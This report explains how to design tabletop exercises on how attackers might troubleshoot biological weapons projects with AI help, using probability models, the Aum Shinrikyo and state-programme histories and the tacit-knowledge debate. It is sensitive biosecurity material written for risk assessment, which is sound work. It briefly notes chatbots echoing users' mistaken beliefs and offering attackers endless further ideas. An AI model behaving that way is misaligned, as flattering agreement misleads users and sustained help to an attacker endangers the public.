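# Tabletop Exercises for Studying How Attackers Troubleshoot Biological Projects with AI Help

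## What is a tabletop exercise, and what is troubleshooting?

A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which players say what they would do in an invented situation and a facilitator tells them what happens as a result. Suppose the players are three friends who brew beer at home. The facilitator tells them that their third batch has spoiled, like the first two, and that they can afford perhaps two more. They have to decide what to check, whom to ask and whether to continue. Nobody brews anything during the session. An observer records what the friends propose, in what order, and how they respond when the facilitator says the fourth batch has turned sour as well.

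Researchers could use the same format to study how people might attempt a biological or chemical attack. The players take the role of the attackers, without anyone handling any material. The facilitator tells them that a step has failed, and the organisers record how they try to recover. Some players use an AI assistant (a chatbot built on a large language model) and others work without one.

### Responding to an attack and attempting one

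Tabletops vary in how much the players can change. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, describes basic and more advanced forms. In a basic tabletop, the players work through a list of problems in a fixed scenario. In a more advanced one, they receive scripted messages that alter the scenario, and their decisions affect what happens next. Exercise designers call such a message an inject; the news about the fourth batch is one. An exercise about troubleshooting needs the advanced form, because the second failure tests the players properly only if their response to the first still affects the scenario.

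It also borrows from games, which FEMA classes separately. In a game, the consequences of a move can follow a script, or someone can decide them on the spot. In an exercise about a technical project, that person is an adjudicator, an expert who rules on whether a proposed action works.

Most tabletops start with a crisis, such as an attack, flood or outbreak, and the players have to respond to it. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) describes the usual pattern in computer security, in which the facilitator sets out an attack, perhaps a ransomware infection already under way, and the teams respond as they would at work. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists tabletops among the measures that could keep AI-related crises between states from escalating. Neither use requires anyone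 to consider how the attacker got that far or how many times he failed on the way.

In attacker role-play, the players act as the people planning the attack so that the organisers can learn how they would go about it. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop with one such session, which lasted about an hour. Teams of four or five experts played a well-resourced group that wanted to cause harm with a biological agent and was deciding whether to acquire a hypothetical AI tool, originally proposed for disease surveillance. They had to say how the tool would improve their plan. The teams found that it made the work less efficient and more complicated than simpler alternatives would. A crisis-response exercise would be unlikely to produce that result, since its players never have to weigh the attacker's options.

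"Red teaming" is a confusing term here because it has different meanings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses it in its taxonomy of biological safety tests to mean experts probing a model, often by simulating misuse, to see what harmful help they can get from it and whether its safeguards hold. Other researchers use it for role-play by people pretending to be attackers. In this report, attacker role-play means an exercise that studies the players' behaviour, with AI as one of the tools they may use.

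### Plans, benchmarks and laboratories

In a planning trial, people write a plan, with or without AI, and experts score it. Tabletop exercises can overlap with planning trials. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research institute RAND by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), teams role-played attackers and each produced a written plan for experts to score. A troubleshooting exercise differs from a planning trial because the first plan is the starting point for play rather than the outcome of the study.

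A question-and-answer benchmark usually has no human player. Researchers give a model a fixed set of questions and count the right answers, so the test is easy to repeat and its results are easy to compare across models. Some benchmarks include troubleshooting questions. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which language models troubleshot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested. That is a striking result about diagnosis, but whoever writes such a question has already noticed the failure and chosen which details to mention, and nobody has to carry out the answer and see whether it works.

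In a wet-lab trial, people do physical work with biological or chemical materials, usually following a harmless procedure that requires relevant skills. For example, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers gave participants a complex procedure common in biological research and either ChatGPT o1 plus the internet or the internet alone. The study, which they called a pilot, was too small to yield statistically significant results. Still, a participant in a laboratory can fail without a facilitator announcing it, and any remedy they try either works or doesn't. In a tabletop exercise, an adjudicator has to judge whether the remedy would have worked, and may be wrong.

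That is the main drawback of the tabletop format. Its advantage is that it saves time, because organisers can cover weeks of waiting in a sentence. They can also present every team with the same failure, and study decisions that a laboratory trial would normally leave out, such as whether to abandon the project or bring in another person.

### Troubleshooting, tacit knowledge and uplift

Troubleshooting here means noticing a failure, finding its cause, choosing a remedy and trying again, in that order. People can go wrong at any step. The brewers may not notice that a batch is bad until they open the bottles. They may blame the yeast when the cause is a dirty hose. They may identify the hose but clean it badly, or get all of this right but give up one batch too early.

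An AI assistant might help a lot with one part of troubleshooting and hardly at all with another. If the brewers describe a sour smell, it can suggest a list of causes and an order in which to test them. But it cannot taste the beer, and if the brewers don't mention the hose because they think it irrelevant, the advice may be sensible and still miss the fault. Photographs would help somewhat, but someone still has to know what is worth photographing.

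Knowing that often takes tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. An experienced brewer can recognise a healthy fermentation without being able to list everything she is looking at. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy separates the knowledge needed to carry out a step from the tacit knowledge needed to troubleshoot it.

Researchers disagree about how large a barrier this is. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant obstacles for non-experts, even when AI makes information easier to get, but it also notes an analysis arguing that such assessments overstate the obstacle. The answer seems to depend on what kind of failure stops people. Written advice will do little if most failures come from poor manual skill, but a good assistant could matter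 a great deal if most come from wrong inferences about what happened that someone could correct in a few sentences. Researchers could observe those inferences in an exercise where players talk through their reasoning, but they would learn almost nothing about the players' manual skill.

Uplift is the improvement in performance that AI access brings over a stated baseline, usually internet search alone. If players with an assistant recover from 60% of failures, that could be a large effect or none, depending on how often similar players recover without it. If players with only a search engine recover from 45%, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a third more recoveries.

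Papers define the baseline slightly differently. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares AI with other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search, open literature and community forums.

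A home brewer with a spoiled batch can describe it on an online forum and get an answer from someone who has seen the same problem. A person with something to hide can read old threads, but he risks drawing attention if he posts about his own failure. A control group that may ask strangers for help therefore has a stronger baseline than a secretive actor would, so the study could understate what a private AI assistant adds.

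The laboratory pilot distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", which shows up in the physical work and depends partly on whether an AI system can convey tacit knowledge. A tabletop exercise can measure whether people make better decisions after a failure, which is more than a gain in knowledge but less than real uplift in this sense.

### Why the score of a first plan is weak evidence

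Take two home brewers whose recipes a judge scores exactly the same. Each has a one-in-five chance that the first batch comes out well. After a failure, the first brewer changes things more or less at random, and each further batch has a 10% chance. The second keeps notes and tests the likeliest cause, and each further batch has a 50% chance. More generally, if $p$ is the chance of success on the first attempt, $r$ the chance on each later one, and $n$ the number of attempts the brewer can afford, the chance of succeeding at least once is

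$$1 - (1-p)(1-r)^{n-1}$$

With four batches, the first brewer succeeds about 42% of the time and the second 90%. These numbers are invented and the model is crude (in reality $r$ would change from one attempt to the next). But the judge who read the recipes could not see the difference, because a plan's score measures $p$ at best. Only $p$ matters when there is a single attempt, and $r$ matters more as the number of attempts grows.

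On the scale that Mouton and colleagues used, the top mark was for a plan with no discernible flaws. A reader can find flaws in a written plan, but mostly can't tell from it whether the team would notice that a step had failed without an obvious sign, or would spend its remaining money pursuing the wrong explanation.

Plan scores are probably some guide to how well a team would recover from failures. People who understand why each step is there should write better plans and also diagnose failures better, and a careful plan may include fallback options. But AI assistance could weaken this connection. A model may write a fluent plan, with fallbacks, for people who understand little of it, and a high score would then reflect the model's knowledge more than the team's ability to cope. An assistant could also add nothing to the plans of competent writers and still be useful when something unexpected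 happens in week six. A planning trial therefore can't establish or rule out uplift in troubleshooting.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the plan-writing trial on biological risk in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill, troubleshooting or whether the protocols would work.

### How much direct evidence exists

Tabletop exercises are common in biosecurity (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, has run several), but no published one appears to be devoted to how attackers handle repeated failure. Private ones may exist. Organisers would have good reason not to publish them, since a transcript showing which advice rescued a failing project would be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread creates a risk.

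The published attacker role-play does not address how attackers troubleshoot with AI help. In the workshop that Batalis and colleagues describe, participants playing attackers suggested ways to misuse a tool, and the organisers wanted a wide range of ideas rather than a measurement of risk. The RAND teams worked for much longer, but their task was to produce a written plan.

Judging by computer security, the wider practice of tabletop exercises also has little tradition of measurement to borrow from. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) screened 140 papers and reviewed 14 in detail. Only three of the 14 dealt with assessing the participants. Most of the exercises also followed a linear series of injects, which suits training but not troubleshooting, where the next inject should depend on what the players just tried. Biosecurity exercises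 may be better documented, though most also have training or policy aims.

Tests of AI models rely heavily on questions. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy includes a non-exhaustive list of 18 public documents from 2023 and 2024 on biological safety tests. Twelve involve benchmarks and six involve a controlled study. The Forum's later report, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes threat simulations, in which novices work through a core sequence of steps with or without a model and researchers compare success rates. Such a study could record every failed attempt and what the participant did next. But it would be expensive, and the Forum points out that the set-up removes obstacles a real attacker would face, such as getting into a laboratory and obtaining materials.

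## Why does it matter how an attacker handles failure?

Technical projects rarely work the first time. Even scientists with a proper laboratory, experienced colleagues and nothing to hide spend much of their time working out why something went wrong. An attacker would have the same problem and fewer people to ask, so his success would depend on how he responds to each failure as well as on the quality of his plan. AI assistance could change both, possibly by different amounts.

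### The troubleshooting loop

Troubleshooting is a loop, because each new attempt produces another result to check. People leave the loop when they succeed, change course or give up. The home brewers with the spoiled batches can serve as an example, since an assistant can help or mislead them in much the same ways as it could anyone with a practical project.

The brewers can only notice a failure if they know what a good result looks like. Novices are probably weak here, and an assistant can help a lot just by describing what to expect and suggesting a check before the next step, which the brewers may not have known to do. But if they write that the batch looks fine, the assistant will probably accept that and explain how to proceed. It can also make the opposite mistake and persuade them to pour away good beer, in which case they lose a batch too.

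An assistant would probably be most useful for finding the cause of a failure, because its training data contains far more accounts of spoiled beer than any one brewer will ever hear. It can list likely causes and propose a test to tell two of them apart. But it can also sound confident when it is wrong. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. (The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to ChatGPT o1.) That error is fairly harmless because anyone can see that the button isn't there. A wrong diagnosis stated just as confidently is worse because it sounds plausible, so the brewers act on it and learn that it was wrong only after another batch has gone sour.

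A related problem is that chatbots tend to agree with what the user already thinks. If the brewers ask whether the yeast is to blame, the chatbot may give them plausible reasons why it is, while a friend in the kitchen would have pointed at the hose. This matters more when a group's leader has made up his mind, because the chatbot's agreement gives everyone else a reason to stop arguing.

An assistant can help the brewers choose a remedy by comparing costs and delays, and it can advise them to change one thing at a time so that they can see what effect it has. But it can also suggest six improvements at once. The batch may then come out well without anyone knowing why, which becomes a problem if the next one fails. Too much advice can also cause delays. Participants in the Los Alamos pilot reported that o1's answers were often so detailed that sifting through them slowed the work down.

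The last decision, whether to go on, is less technical. A friend might tell the brewers that they have spent enough, but an assistant asked for another idea will nearly always have one. That could rescue a project whose owners were about to give up one batch too early, or it could keep a hopeless project going for months. If the hopeless project is an attack, prolonging it has one benefit, because it uses up the attacker's money and time, but it also means that he is still trying. The assistant might also suggest an easier way to reach the same end, which a study would miss if it recorded only whether the original project recovered.

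Help at one point of the loop may achieve little, because the points depend on one another. As an invented example, suppose a team notices 80% of its failures, finds the cause of half of those it notices, and chooses a good remedy for 70% of those it understands. It then deals properly with 28% of its failures. An assistant that always supplied a good remedy once the team knew the cause would raise this to 40%. An assistant that only helped with diagnosis, so that the team found the cause of 80% of the failures it noticed instead of 50%, would raise it to about 45%.

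### Four stages and a limited number of tries

A simple model shows how much recovery from failure can matter over a whole project. The attacker must complete four stages in order. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability $p$, and he can retry a stage after a failure. His budget $B$ is the total number of attempts he can make before money, time, secrecy or will runs out.

He finishes if he collects four successes within the budget. (If he gets there early, imagine that he goes on making attempts that no longer count for anything.) So the chance of finishing is the chance of at least four successes in $B$ attempts:

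$$P(\text{finish}) = \sum_{k=4}^{B} \binom{B}{k} p^k (1-p)^{B-k}$$

| Attempt budget | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (one attempt per stage) | 0.16% | 0.81% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 7.0% |
| 12 | 21% | 51% |

The project is almost certain to fail at either value of $p$ if the attacker gets only one attempt per stage. With twelve attempts, the same modest increase in $p$ raises the chance of success from one in five to one in two.

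Persistence can greatly increase an attacker's chance of finishing. Going from six attempts to twelve at $p = 0.2$ multiplies that chance by about twelve. To get the same result with only six attempts, the attacker would have to raise $p$ to roughly 0.42. A clumsy group that can keep going may therefore be more dangerous than a considerably better one that has to stop early, and an assessment that looks mainly at skill could miss this.

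In the model, the size of an AI effect also depends on how it is reported. Moving $p$ from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies the chance of finishing by five with four attempts, but by only two and a half with twelve. In percentage points, the gain is larger with twelve attempts (about 30 points) than with four (0.65 points). The gain in percentage points is usually the more important measure for someone worried about actual attacks, and by that measure the same assistant makes the most difference for people who can fail and try again.

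So far $p$ has been the same for first attempts and repeats, but the two can differ. Suppose AI raises the chance that the first attempt at each stage works from 0.2 to 0.3, but leaves the chance for repeats at 0.2. With twelve attempts, the chance of finishing rises from 21% to 30%. If AI instead raises only the chance that repeats work, to 0.3, the chance of finishing rises to 40%. With six attempts, better first attempts help more, giving a 4.6% chance of finishing compared with 2.8% for better repeats, because a project that finishes in six attempts has room for only two repeats.

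An assistant could also change $B$. Advice that avoids wasted materials leaves money for more attempts, and a private assistant may spare the attacker some risky conversations. Bad advice uses up attempts, so an assistant could raise $p$ slightly but send its user on enough long detours to cancel the gain.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats attempts as independent, like rolls of a die, but real attempts are not. If people learn from a failure, later attempts are better than earlier ones and the model underestimates the chance of success. But people also repeat their mistakes, and a team with a mistaken belief about how a stage works will carry that belief into every attempt.

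Suppose there is an even chance at each stage that the team holds a mistaken belief which makes every attempt fail, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. A first attempt at any stage still works 20% of the time on average, as before. But the chance of finishing in twelve attempts is now about 5%, not 21%. Even unlimited attempts would raise it only to 6.25%, because the team needs to be free of mistaken beliefs at all four stages. Correcting mistaken beliefs would therefore help far more than making further attempts. If someone corrected each mistaken belief half the time, the chance of having one at each stage would fall from one half to one quarter, and the chance of finishing in twelve attempts would rise to about 25%.

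The model also assumes that the attacker always knows when an attempt has failed. Suppose instead that he misses one failure in ten and carries on to the next stage without ever discovering the fault, which ruins the project. At $p = 0.2$ with twelve attempts, his chance of finishing drops from 21% to about 12%. Even with unlimited attempts it is only 26%, since each extra attempt is another opportunity to miss a failure. Noticing failures is therefore one of the most valuable parts of the loop. An AI assistant that prompts him to check could help him greatly, while one that reassures him could ruin the project.

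Other simplifications matter less for the argument. A late attempt may use far more of the budget than an early one, and a late failure can send the team back to the first stage. Attackers also don't know their budget in advance. The police can end it in an afternoon, or a leader who refuses to admit defeat can extend it. Both happened, or nearly happened, in the best-documented case.

### What a well-funded cult did about its failures

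Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that began as a yoga studio in the 1980s and came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. In 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. It had also spent years on a biological programme that seems to have harmed nobody. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their second edition (2012) concentrates on the difficulties the group ran into.

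Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, drew out its lessons for the biological side in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He points out that the group had ample resources. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in a neighbouring field. But it lacked patience with technical problems. Bleek describes short attention spans in its approach to buying equipment and, later, to biological work.

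The group handled feedback badly. It began large-scale production without evidence that an earlier, more basic step had worked. Once, its own test showed no effect, and it went ahead with an attack anyway. It noticed the failure, or could easily have noticed it, but skipped the rest of the loop. This is a different problem from not knowing what to check. An assistant could have told the members that the test result was bad news, but they already had the result.

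The group also kept switching projects. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The group took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, though the police apparently didn't know they existed. Two years later it started a different biological project, and when that produced no casualties, it returned to the first one. It ran the chemical programme throughout, and this eventually replaced the biological work. With each switch, the group lost some of what its members might have learned. But the last switch was also, in a sense, successful troubleshooting, because the group gave up on a method that wasn't working and killed people with another. A definition of recovery that covers only the original project would count this as a failure.

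Secrecy explains part of the haste. According to an account of the Danzig study in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, secrecy and hierarchy can limit such groups by stopping them from using materials they could easily obtain. The account also stresses that these groups fail repeatedly and keep trying. Bleek agrees that repeated failure did not deter the group, and adds that the lack of consequences emboldened it. After neighbours complained about a smell from one of its buildings, the police visited and took samples, but no one tested them until after the subway attack, so the group had more chances to try than it should have had.

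According to Bleek, the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American officials had exaggerated how easy biological weapons were to develop, to lure groups like his into wasting their time. By that explanation, nobody in the group was at fault for its failures.

Bleek argues that the group's failure was overdetermined, meaning that if the group had overcome the obstacle that stopped it, it would still have faced several others. This suggests that one good piece of advice would not have rescued the programme, and that an assistant available at every stage might have made more difference than a single consultation. Bleek also thinks the outcome owed as much to the group's bungling as to the difficulty of the work, so a more competent group might do better. It's hard to tell how much each contributed from a single case, especially such a strange one.

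### Secrecy, loyalty and lost know-how in larger programmes

State programmes had far more money and many more trained people, but they had some of the same troubles. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies how organisations gain and lose weapons knowledge by comparing the American and Soviet programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that their progress depended much less on access to materials and published science than people assume, and a great deal on how the work was managed and organised. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a discussion among scholars, sets out her evidence, several objections and her reply.

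Most of the cases involved secrecy, which keeps people from comparing failures. In the Soviet programme, which became illegal after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, some innovative facilities made progress, but the programme was so fragmented that what they learned did not spread. A failure that one site had already understood could presumably happen again at another. In a 2012 article with the same title as the book, Ouagrham-Gormley argues more generally that clandestine work puts tighter limits on the spread of knowledge, and that this hurts small programmes as well as large ones.

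Secret programmes also tend to pick people for the wrong reasons. Iraq started with a reasonably strong scientific base, then pushed out professional scientists in favour of party loyalists. Soviet managers, under pressure from central planning and political interference, concentrated on following the correct procedure, and some results were false. When a frightened subordinate reports a failure as a success, nobody can troubleshoot it. In the model, this raises the share of unnoticed failures, however skilled the staff are.

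Staff turnover and moving people or equipment can also set a project back. Both superpowers met long delays, extra costs and repeated failures when they tried to transfer work between sites or teams. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how in the same way when it moved its operations out of Tokyo for security reasons. The American programme, which was legal for most of its life, also suffered from repeated reorganisations, weak coordination and low priority. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds in the roundtable reply that the programme had nobody to keep political leaders informed and maintain funding, so projects stopped and started. Such interruptions set a team back by more than the time it spends stopped.

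The reviewers in Eden and colleagues admire Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, but they also raise objections. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies nuclear programmes, asks how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if its organisation was as bad as she says. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists somewhere to hide from Moscow, whereas Iraqi scientists had nowhere to hide from Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous and that some facility directors managed to work around the system. She also points to South Africa, where scientists' freedom from political control allowed the director to divert the programme's resources for personal gain. She thinks no single factor decides the outcome, which is probably right, but it makes the theory hard to test with five cases.

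Hymans also complains that the book never clearly defines success. She replies that a working weapon is one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, which is the definition given in one of the book's footnotes. By that standard, the American and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three failed. But Hymans notes that South Africa's programme produced the assassination weapons it had set out to make. Anyone studying whether attackers recover from failure therefore has to ask what lesser result they would accept, since a group that lowers its aim after repeated setbacks may still hurt people.

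It is also unclear which attackers these lessons apply to. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that Aum Shinrikyo, with its money and stable surroundings, operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. Philip Egert, another reviewer, doubts that a group under pressure would persist with such a slow and uncertain project when it could carry out a conventional attack on a date of its choosing. A person working alone has no rival departments or subordinates to lie to him, but also nobody to correct him.

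None of these accounts was written with chatbots in mind, but several of the problems they describe arose because secretive groups had too few people they could both trust and learn from. An AI assistant might partly fill that gap. It doesn't resign, it has no reason to fear the leader, and it can give the same advice at two sites that aren't allowed to communicate. It would help much less with the other problems, because it would reason from any false results members gave it and couldn't make an impatient leader wait. The historical cases therefore don't support a simple forecast in either direction, but they do suggest that a study which gives each player honest feedback and a cooperative team leaves out some of the main reasons real programmes failed.

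### Is tacit knowledge a lasting barrier?

A team splitting up or a colleague leaving would matter much less if everything an attacker needed were in writing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, as Egert quotes her, calls tacit knowledge "local, person specific, private, and noncumulative". On this view, each new group has to learn much of it for itself.

Kathleen Vogel, who studies the social side of science and technology, described both sides of the dispute in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (Volume 57, Number 3, 2013). Supporters of what she calls the "biotech revolution" model expect the barrier to fall as difficult techniques become automated and routine, and as suppliers sell what scientists used to make themselves. People with less training can then do more, which is usually called deskilling. Supporters of the "biotech evolution" model reply that new techniques spread slowly and unevenly,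 because making them work depends on particular people and places. Vogel, who belongs to the second camp, lists troubleshooting among the things that intelligence assessments have tended to leave out.

Her case rests on studies of how scientists work. People who write instructions usually assume that the reader can adapt the method and troubleshoot it. But even highly skilled practitioners sometimes can't carry out a published technique without training in the laboratory that introduced it. Once experts have mastered a procedure, the tricks that make it work become so familiar that they leave them out of the written account, and it may take an outsider's questions to recover them. Some of the knowledge exists only in the habits of a team whose members have different specialities, which is one reason why breaking up a team can do so much damage.

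Vogel also cites long-term case studies in which new biotechnologies typically took about 35 years to mature and become useful. This is weaker evidence about attackers, who might need something to work only once. As she acknowledges, the studies concern commercial products, which a company must be able to make reliably and repeatedly.

The historical programmes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Alexander Montgomery, another of the roundtable reviewers, remarks that the Soviet programme had so many problems that it is a wonder it produced anything useful. It is therefore a poor test of whether new techniques lower the barrier, since almost any technique would have been hard to use successfully there. In her 2016 introduction to the roundtable, written before today's AI chatbots existed, Lynn Eden asks whether the argument will hold for newer methods in biology and under what circumstances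 tacit knowledge matters.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, drawing on the sociologist Harry Collins, distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. People could put some of it into words, but in practice they share it only when they are in contact with each other, perhaps because nobody realised that the other person didn't know it. Other tacit knowledge can't be put into words, because it depends on unconscious skill or is too complex to describe.

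An AI assistant seems likely to erode the first kind. It can ask the outsider's questions, and its training data includes many sources, such as forum threads about things going wrong, that spell out what the official instructions omit. It can do much less about the second kind unless it can watch the user work, and even then it can't practise for him. Tests and laboratory trials have started to measure how well current models do with either, but nobody seems to know what share of failures comes from each kind.

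The two camps also tend to talk about the barrier as if an attacker either had the skill or did not. Vogel reports Collins's account that people acquire tacit knowledge either by example, from someone who already has it, or by doing, through painstaking trial and error. A secretive actor has little access to the first route but can take the second, which requires repeated attempts. In the four-stage model, someone with $p = 0.2$ needs twenty attempts on average to finish and someone with $p = 0.3$ needs about thirteen. An assistant that made each failure more instructive would lower the barrier even if it never conveyed any manual skill, because its user would reach the necessary skill in fewer attempts. That could determine whether an actor who can make only fifteen attempts succeeds, but it would not help one who has to stop after three.

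Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has tried to estimate how much AI help could raise the risk of bioterrorism. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes two hypothetical future systems: an "AI Lab Coach" that teaches specialised laboratory skills and troubleshoots experiments, and an "AI Ops Coach" that helps plan and carry out an attack. Righetti's model breaks an attack by a lone actor or very small group into stages. One input is the share of people with a science degree who could do the technical laboratory work, which he supposes the coaches would raise from about 1% to about 11%. He estimates that if both coaches existed and nobody took further precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

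Those figures show how much the estimate depends on the dispute over tacit knowledge, but they can't settle it, because the rise from 1% to 11% is an assumption about a future system that nobody has observed. The uncertainty is also very large. Righetti's 90% range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year, so its bottom end equals his central estimate without the coaches. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave broadly similar medians, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The single input for laboratory success also leaves open how people would come to succeed. It counts someone who succeeds on the second attempt the same as someone who needs twenty, although only the first is likely to have the money, secrecy and patience to finish.

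## How is an exercise about troubleshooting designed and run?

An exercise could show some of the details that a single figure for laboratory success, like Righetti's, leaves out, such as how many attempts a team spends on a wrong explanation before dropping it. There is no standard procedure, but organisers could borrow most of the parts from computer-security tabletops, expert workshops and tests of AI models.

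### The question and the actor

The organisers need a question before they write a scenario. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from 25 exercises with 743 participants, most of them students. One lesson is that designers who start building too early tend to cover topics they find interesting rather than gaps the participants have. The equivalent mistake in research is an exciting scenario that doesn't answer a specific question. The question should be narrow enough that the organisers know what to vary and what to record, such as "When a novice team's first explanation is wrong, does an assistant reduce the number of attempts before the team drops it?" rather than "Does AI help attackers troubleshoot?"

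Next they have to decide whom the players represent. AI companies are often vague about this in their safety policies. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) compared the policies of twelve developers. One describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars on computing. Others mention "well-resourced" actors without saying what the resources are, and four describe no actor at all. Zhang instead proposes describing actors by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Most of these attributes translate directly into rules for an exercise.

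| Attribute | Lowest and highest tier | What it could set in an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into a chatbot; makes breakthroughs in AI | Which AI tools the players get |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; intuitive mastery | Who can play |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people; an institution of 100 or more | Team size and leadership |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources; large permanent facilities | Which checks the players can make |
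| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; over $10 million | What the players can buy |
| Time horizon | Under a day; over six months | How many attempts fit |

A team with $1,000 can't pay for a $5,000 test, and a team with a month can't repeat a step that takes three weeks. Zhang wants developers to set the attacker profile before they run a study, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before they see the data. Otherwise the organisers could decide afterwards which kind of attacker their players had represented.

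But the tiers are easy to misapply. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, with little money and several months to spare. Zhang puts him in the second tier for technical sophistication, which is for people who run AI models on equipment they control. Yet Zhang also describes him as having little experience beyond ordinary chatbots, which would put him in the first tier. In an exercise, this mistake would change which assistant the players use.

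The limits on money and time should have some basis in real cases. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Zhang also cites American data in which one case in five took no more than ten days to plan and 98% took less than three years. Most of these were presumably bombings and shootings, and a biological project might well take longer. Still, if an exercise gives a small cell two years and a million dollars, its designers need to explain why.

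The six attributes leave out motive because Zhang's profiles describe what an actor can do. A troubleshooting exercise has to include it, since motive affects whether the actor carries on after a failure. The brief should at least state what he wants, how much he fears getting caught and what lesser result he would accept. But the organisers shouldn't fix his determination completely. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, point out that access to a model may make an actor more confident of success, which would increase the threat even if the model's advice were poor. The exercise can't detect this effect if the organisers tell the players to continue whatever happens.

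The Ackerman paper, the first in a series on testing models for help with bacterial weapons, also explains why one profile isn't enough. A state starts out knowing far more than a small extremist cell and would ask an AI model different questions, so an answer that greatly helps the cell might be worthless to the state. The paper argues that low-skill actors deserve particular attention because they are more likely to attempt an attack and could gain more from a model's help. An exercise about them would need different players, and probably different failures, from one about a state.

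### Experts or novices?

Novices suit the role of a low-skill attacker because experts can't forget what they know. The Ackerman team couldn't recruit attackers to write the questions an attacker might ask, so it used seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology, such as graduate students in other fields.

Zhang's tiers suggest another reason to avoid experts. People in the fourth tier of domain knowledge carry out procedures and troubleshoot them without help, so an assistant has little room to improve the skill that the exercise is about. But novices are poor stand-ins for the radicalised researcher, and for that role Zhang recommends participants with doctorates or similar experience rather than second-year undergraduates.

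Novices also need more preparation. In Batalis and colleagues' workshop, even the experts were sometimes outside their own field, and without a shared background their conversations occasionally wandered or stayed abstract. Batalis and colleagues suggest an introductory session, but in a troubleshooting exercise it has to be short, because every hour of teaching moves the players further from the profile they are meant to match. Zhang suggests giving participants hints about things the actor would already know, and time to get used to the set-up. A practice failure on an unrelated task, such as a cake that hasn't risen, would give them that practice without teaching them about the subject of the exercise.

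Team size depends on the profile too. Batalis and colleagues used groups of four or five, each with a moderator who took notes. A lone actor calls for a single player, but people working alone mostly think in silence. The organisers can ask the player to think aloud, which reveals their reasoning but may also improve it.

Players aren't spending their own money and don't risk arrest, so they will probably try again after a failure more often than the attacker they represent would. Organisers could reward success and also let players keep part of any unspent budget. This would give players a reason to stop, but no sensible payment can reproduce the fear of prison.

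### Writing the failures

Batalis and colleagues found that detailed assumptions reduced unproductive "what if" debates. When they left details open, groups sometimes spent their time arguing about what to focus on, but those discussions also produced the most valuable ideas. An exercise that compares teams needs a detailed scenario, but it shouldn't give players a list of actions to choose from, because the list would have to include the right answer.

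The organisers can fix every failure in advance, for example by telling each team that its second stage has failed, whatever it did. All teams then face the same problem, but a careful team fails just as a careless one does and will soon conclude that its choices don't matter. Drawing failures by chance is fairer to careful teams if the odds depend on what they did, but it adds luck, and with only a dozen teams luck can easily hide the effect of an assistant. An adjudicator who decides each failure on the spot can respond to anything the players do, but may be stricter at the end of the week than at the start.

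A reasonable compromise is to give every team the same underlying fault and let the outcome depend on what the team does about it. Before the session, the organisers write a fault sheet that gives the true cause, what players would see if they made particular checks, and which remedies would work. A team that corrects the fault in the first round does not face it in later rounds.

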